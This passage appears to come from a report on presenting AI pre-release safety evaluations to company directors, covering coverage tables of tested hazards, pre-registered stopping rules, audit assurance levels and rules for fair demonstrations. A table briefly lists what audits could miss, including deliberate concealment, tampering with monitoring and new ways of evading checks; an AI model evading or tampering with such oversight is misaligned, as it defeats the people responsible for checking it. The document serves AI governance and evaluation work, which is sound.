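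| Helps a user make a chemical weapon | TOO FEW TRIALS. 0 failures in 60 trials. Company, 18 February, version 4.2 | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED |
| Enters systems without permission | Not applicable (no tools) | 5 failures in 300 trials. Company, 19 February, version 4.2 | RESULT WITHHELD. Outside evaluator, 20 February, version 4.2. Company disputes the finding |

Three statements follow the table:

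- Coverage: 3 of 11 combinations tested.
- What would have stopped the release (written on 5 January): usable instructions for a biological or chemical weapon, even once; help with a network attack in more than 1% of trials; or entry into a system without permission in more than 2% of trials.
- Conclusion: we found no reason to stop the release in the three combinations we tested. We draw no conclusion about the other eight.

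A cell can be green only if it counts as tested, and a row can be green only if all its cells are. Under these rules, the page has no green rows, whereas the first page had four. The eight gaps cover all four senses of "untested": five combinations that nobody has tried, one tried only on an earlier version, one tried too few times and one with an unreported result.

The first page hides the gaps mainly by averaging. Its 99.8% for cyberattacks combines 600 trials of version 4.2 in a chat window with 400 trials of version 4.1 on the web. The page also draws attention away from the gaps, because a director looking for the weakest result would ask about the 98.3%, which comes from one of the three combinations the company tested properly.

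The second page gives a director without technical training much better questions:

- Customers will give this agent their files. Why has nobody tested whether it would help with an attack or a weapon in that setting?
- What changed between versions 4.1 and 4.2, and could it affect the web agent's behaviour?
- What did the outside evaluator find on 20 February, and can we read it before we vote?
- Why did you stop after 60 chemical weapons trials, when a model that fails one time in 20 could pass them all?
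- Your limit for entering systems is 2%. Five failures in 300 is 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. Would you release the model if it were 3%?

The last question requires some knowledge of statistics, so the developer should print the upper limit in the cell or have an expert supply it. A director could ask the others by reading the labels. Someone with only the first page could still ask "What haven't you tested?", but would have to think of the question unprompted and rely on management for the answer.

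The page's features have different kinds of support. In this table, "tested" means that researchers tried the idea on lay readers, using material other than AI safety results.

| Feature | Basis | Evidence or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Untested hazards stay in the table | Tested | Students gave a car's missing attributes more weight when a list named them |
| Words mark each gap | Tested | People moderated their ratings of a camera when something alerted them to missing facts |
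| The developer fixes the table and the stopping rule in advance | Borrowed | Scientists register their questions and criteria before an experiment |
| Results lapse when the model changes | Borrowed | Aviation and information security have similar rules |
| Each cell shows trials and failures | Only reasoned | The arithmetic is sound, but many readers hardly take in numerical ranges |
| A row is never greener than its worst cell | Only reasoned | Averages can hide gaps |

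### Agreeing on the table before the tests

The committee, the company and the outside evaluator should agree on the rows, columns, minimum number of trials and stopping rule before testing starts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends this kind of pre-registration because people who have seen early results may adjust their questions to fit them. If the developer in the example had chosen its columns in late February, it could have kept only the chat window and reported that it had tested two of three combinations.

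The columns should match what customers will get. A company can alter a system's behaviour without retraining the model, for example by adding a tool or relaxing a filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse or lose status automatically after a material change. Experts haven't agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. The company could state what it changed and let an independent adviser, chosen and paid by the committee, decide whether an old result still applies.

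No list of hazards is complete, and a tidy table may make readers forget that. It is better to compare the rows with somebody else's list than to add an "other risks" row, which would hardly help. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It checked them against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident that involved a frontier system and caused very significant harm.

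The example table covers only parts of the first two categories. It has no row for model theft or emotional dependence, and no column for versions that only the company's staff use.

Past incidents can't reveal a hazard that has never caused one, so some testers should look for problems without a script. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this essential for discovering new kinds of failure. Anyone should be able to propose a new row at any time, but only the committee should be able to remove one. These measures improve the list but don't answer the objection.

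A real table could also overwhelm its readers. Ten hazards, six settings and four versions make 240 combinations, and the experiment with the Impact Assessment Card suggests lay readers do better with a short document than a long one. But the page needs to show only the version up for release, and the committee can group similar hazards as long as no group turns green before all its members do. If testers have examined four of five kinds of cyberattack, the cell should read "4 of 5 tested" and name the fifth. The full table can go in an appendix.

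A harder problem is that developers may fill cells with weak tests. Running 300 trials for each of the eleven combinations would take 3,300 trials, about twice as many as the developer in the example ran, so its staff would be tempted to use easy ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to pursue a target instead of the outcome it was meant to measure. The minimum shows the committee that 60 chemical weapons trials are too few, but the developer could meet it with 300 easy questions.

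It would help to show in each cell how often the same test detected models known to be dangerous, the positive control that Kaur recommends. The committee's adviser could also examine a few filled cells at random. If three of 11 filled cells contain weak tests, an adviser who examines four of them has a 79% chance of picking at least one weak test. The adviser still has to recognise it as weak, so random checks are only a partial answer.

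### Wording from financial auditing

Auditors have had to explain to lay readers how thoroughly they checked something. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors do enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then give a positive opinion. For limited assurance, they do less work, perhaps examining fewer items or relying more on questions to staff, and accept a higher risk. They then report only whether anything they saw made them believe the information was materially wrong.

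A director could easily take "we found nothing wrong" to mean "nothing is wrong". Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, tested whether lay readers understand the difference. They gave 117 MBA students and 110 experienced auditors a fictional electronics company's report on its water use, along with an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. Participants rated how confident they were that the information was fair, accurate and complete.

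The students were rightly less confident in the information with limited assurance, but they still trusted it more than the auditors did (p = 0.04). With reasonable assurance, the two groups did not differ significantly. The auditors' ratings are a sensible benchmark but not a measure of the truth. Bhaskar and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the assurance report correctly before continuing, so a director who skims may understand less than these students did.

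The standard requires a limited assurance report to state that its assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, but doesn't require a reasonable assurance report to make a similar comparison. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012) found that only better-informed readers could tell the two levels apart under this arrangement. When both kinds of report included a comparison, less informed readers could too. The same change may help readers of AI audits, so an AI auditor should explain the other levels of assurance in every report, including the most thorough.

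The word "limited" is still vague, because under the standard it covers everything from slightly more than trivial assurance to just below reasonable assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for AI companies and lists what an auditor could miss at each.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
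| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The third column is the most useful for a lay reader, and the relevant entry belongs on the committee's page. A level 1 auditor might report that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This sounds much less reassuring beside a note that the auditor could have missed any deliberate concealment. Detecting a company that shows only its favourable results requires a level 2 audit.

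*Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit about $1 million or more. A company that hires its auditor at the end of December can get at most a short level 1 audit by the end of January.

When auditors can't get evidence they need, they call it a "scope limitation", and the standard doesn't allow them to give a clean conclusion. If the missing evidence could matter but would not undermine the whole report, the auditor gives a conclusion that holds "except for" the gap. If it could undermine the whole report, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw. With eight gaps in 11 combinations, "safe except for the untested combinations" would be hard to justify, so the example page draws no conclusion about them.

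This rule has a loophole when the contract covers only the chat window, because an auditor who gets all the evidence about it may have no scope limitation to report. Desai warns that customers might mistake favourable findings from such a narrow assessment for a broader endorsement. The committee can prevent this by requiring the auditor to report against the agreed table, so that combinations outside the contract appear as gaps.

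Two other provisions of the standard suit the table. It counts omissions as misstatements, and it lets auditors reach separate conclusions, at different levels of assurance, on different parts of the same subject. An auditor could therefore give reasonable assurance on one row and limited assurance on another. Experiments have tested the wording for lay readers, but only in company reports, not in reports on AI safety.

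### Attackers, lawsuits and too many warnings

A list of untested hazards could guide attackers to a model's weak points, but directors can read the page confidentially. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the board receive the auditor's full report, while outsiders get a summary of its scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. If a company refuses an auditor access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. A committee could likewise assume the worst about the withheld result in the example until it has read the finding.

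Lawsuits are a more serious difficulty. If an agent damages a customer's files in a setting marked "not tested", the customer's lawyers could use the page to show that the directors knew about the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for auditors and researchers who test in good faith, but this would not protect a developer that released the model despite the gap.

Directors can reduce the danger by ordering the missing test, keeping the setting switched off, or recording why they accepted the risk. The Boeing decisions suggest that directors who keep themselves informed face little risk from shareholder lawsuits, but injured customers sue under different rules. Some company lawyers will therefore advise against writing the gaps down. This objection has no complete answer as long as disclosure is voluntary.

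Constant warnings might also make directors distrust everything or, more likely, notice the warnings and act as before. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes an experiment in which people read a beverage company's press release with or without disclaimers. Those who saw disclaimers rated the information less reliable (4.86 versus 5.36 on a seven-point scale), but both groups then lowered their valuations of the company by about the same amount.

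The page attaches each warning to a particular cell, which is meant to keep readers from distrusting the whole page when they could still rely on the tested cells. It is unknown whether this works, and it probably won't if most cells have warnings at every meeting.

A default rule could keep any setting with an untested serious hazard switched off unless the committee voted to open it. The warnings would then have an effect even when readers are tired of them. In the example, the company could open the chat window after another 240 chemical weapons trials without a failure, while both kinds of agent would have to wait for more tests. With the first page, the committee could only approve or block the whole release. The rule is supported only by reasoning, and it would cost the developer money when an untested setting turned out to be safe.

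### Questions, a second expert and a fair demonstration

Directors should write down their questions before they open the papers, because the papers will influence what they think matters. Each director could send three questions to the committee's secretary without consulting the others. The secretary would then note where in the papers each answer appears, or write "not answered". If a question fits no row of the table, the table may be missing a hazard. This practice counts as tested, though the effect in the air conditioner experiment was small and had disappeared a week later.

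The committee should also hire an adviser to state the strongest doubt about the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. It recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company and that their pay not depend on their findings. The same rules should apply to the adviser, and the committee alone should decide whom to hire or rehire. The committee could require its evaluators to keep records that an experienced outsider could follow, as ISAE 3000 requires of auditors, so that the adviser need not repeat every test.

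This practice is borrowed from the courts. Because an opposing expert can make people doubt good evidence too, the adviser should make a specific claim that someone can check. For the example, it might be:

- Doubt: the model refuses openly harmful requests in a chat window, but an agent could receive the same attack as a series of innocent-looking steps.
- Probability that the agent with customer files would exceed the 1% limit for network attacks: 30%.
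- What would settle it: 300 trials, which would take about a week.

The evaluator should reply in writing before the vote. Because the committee has asked for the strongest doubt, directors might mistake it for a prediction unless it comes with a probability. A 2% chance of catastrophic harm could still justify a delay, but the directors should know that the chance is small.

If the company offers a demonstration, the committee can set these rules:

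- The adviser prepares 20 requests that the presenter has not seen, and a director draws from them at random. Directors without technical training might otherwise choose requests that are too easy.
- The presenter uses the version and settings that customers will get, and states beforehand what would count as a failure.
- The first attempt at each request counts, even if it goes wrong.
- The presenter declares in writing how many attempts the staff made beforehand, how many failed, who prepared the inputs, and what they left out.
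- The presenter plays any recording to the end, and states its original length and every cut.

For dangerous subjects, the adviser can use harmless stand-ins or watch the real test alone and report back. The adviser should also check the presenter's declaration against the system's logs, since the committee cannot otherwise know whether the reported number of attempts is right.

These rules are based only on reasoning, and the arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose again that a safeguard is equally likely to block 90% or 30% of dangerous requests. If it blocks three requests drawn at random, the likelihood ratio is 3³ = 27, and the committee's confidence in the better rate should rise from 50% to 96%. But if the two possible rates are 99.9% and 99%, the same result gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. A fair demonstration can therefore expose a poor safeguard in a few minutes, but to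 tell a good one from an excellent one, the committee has to check the number of trials in the table.
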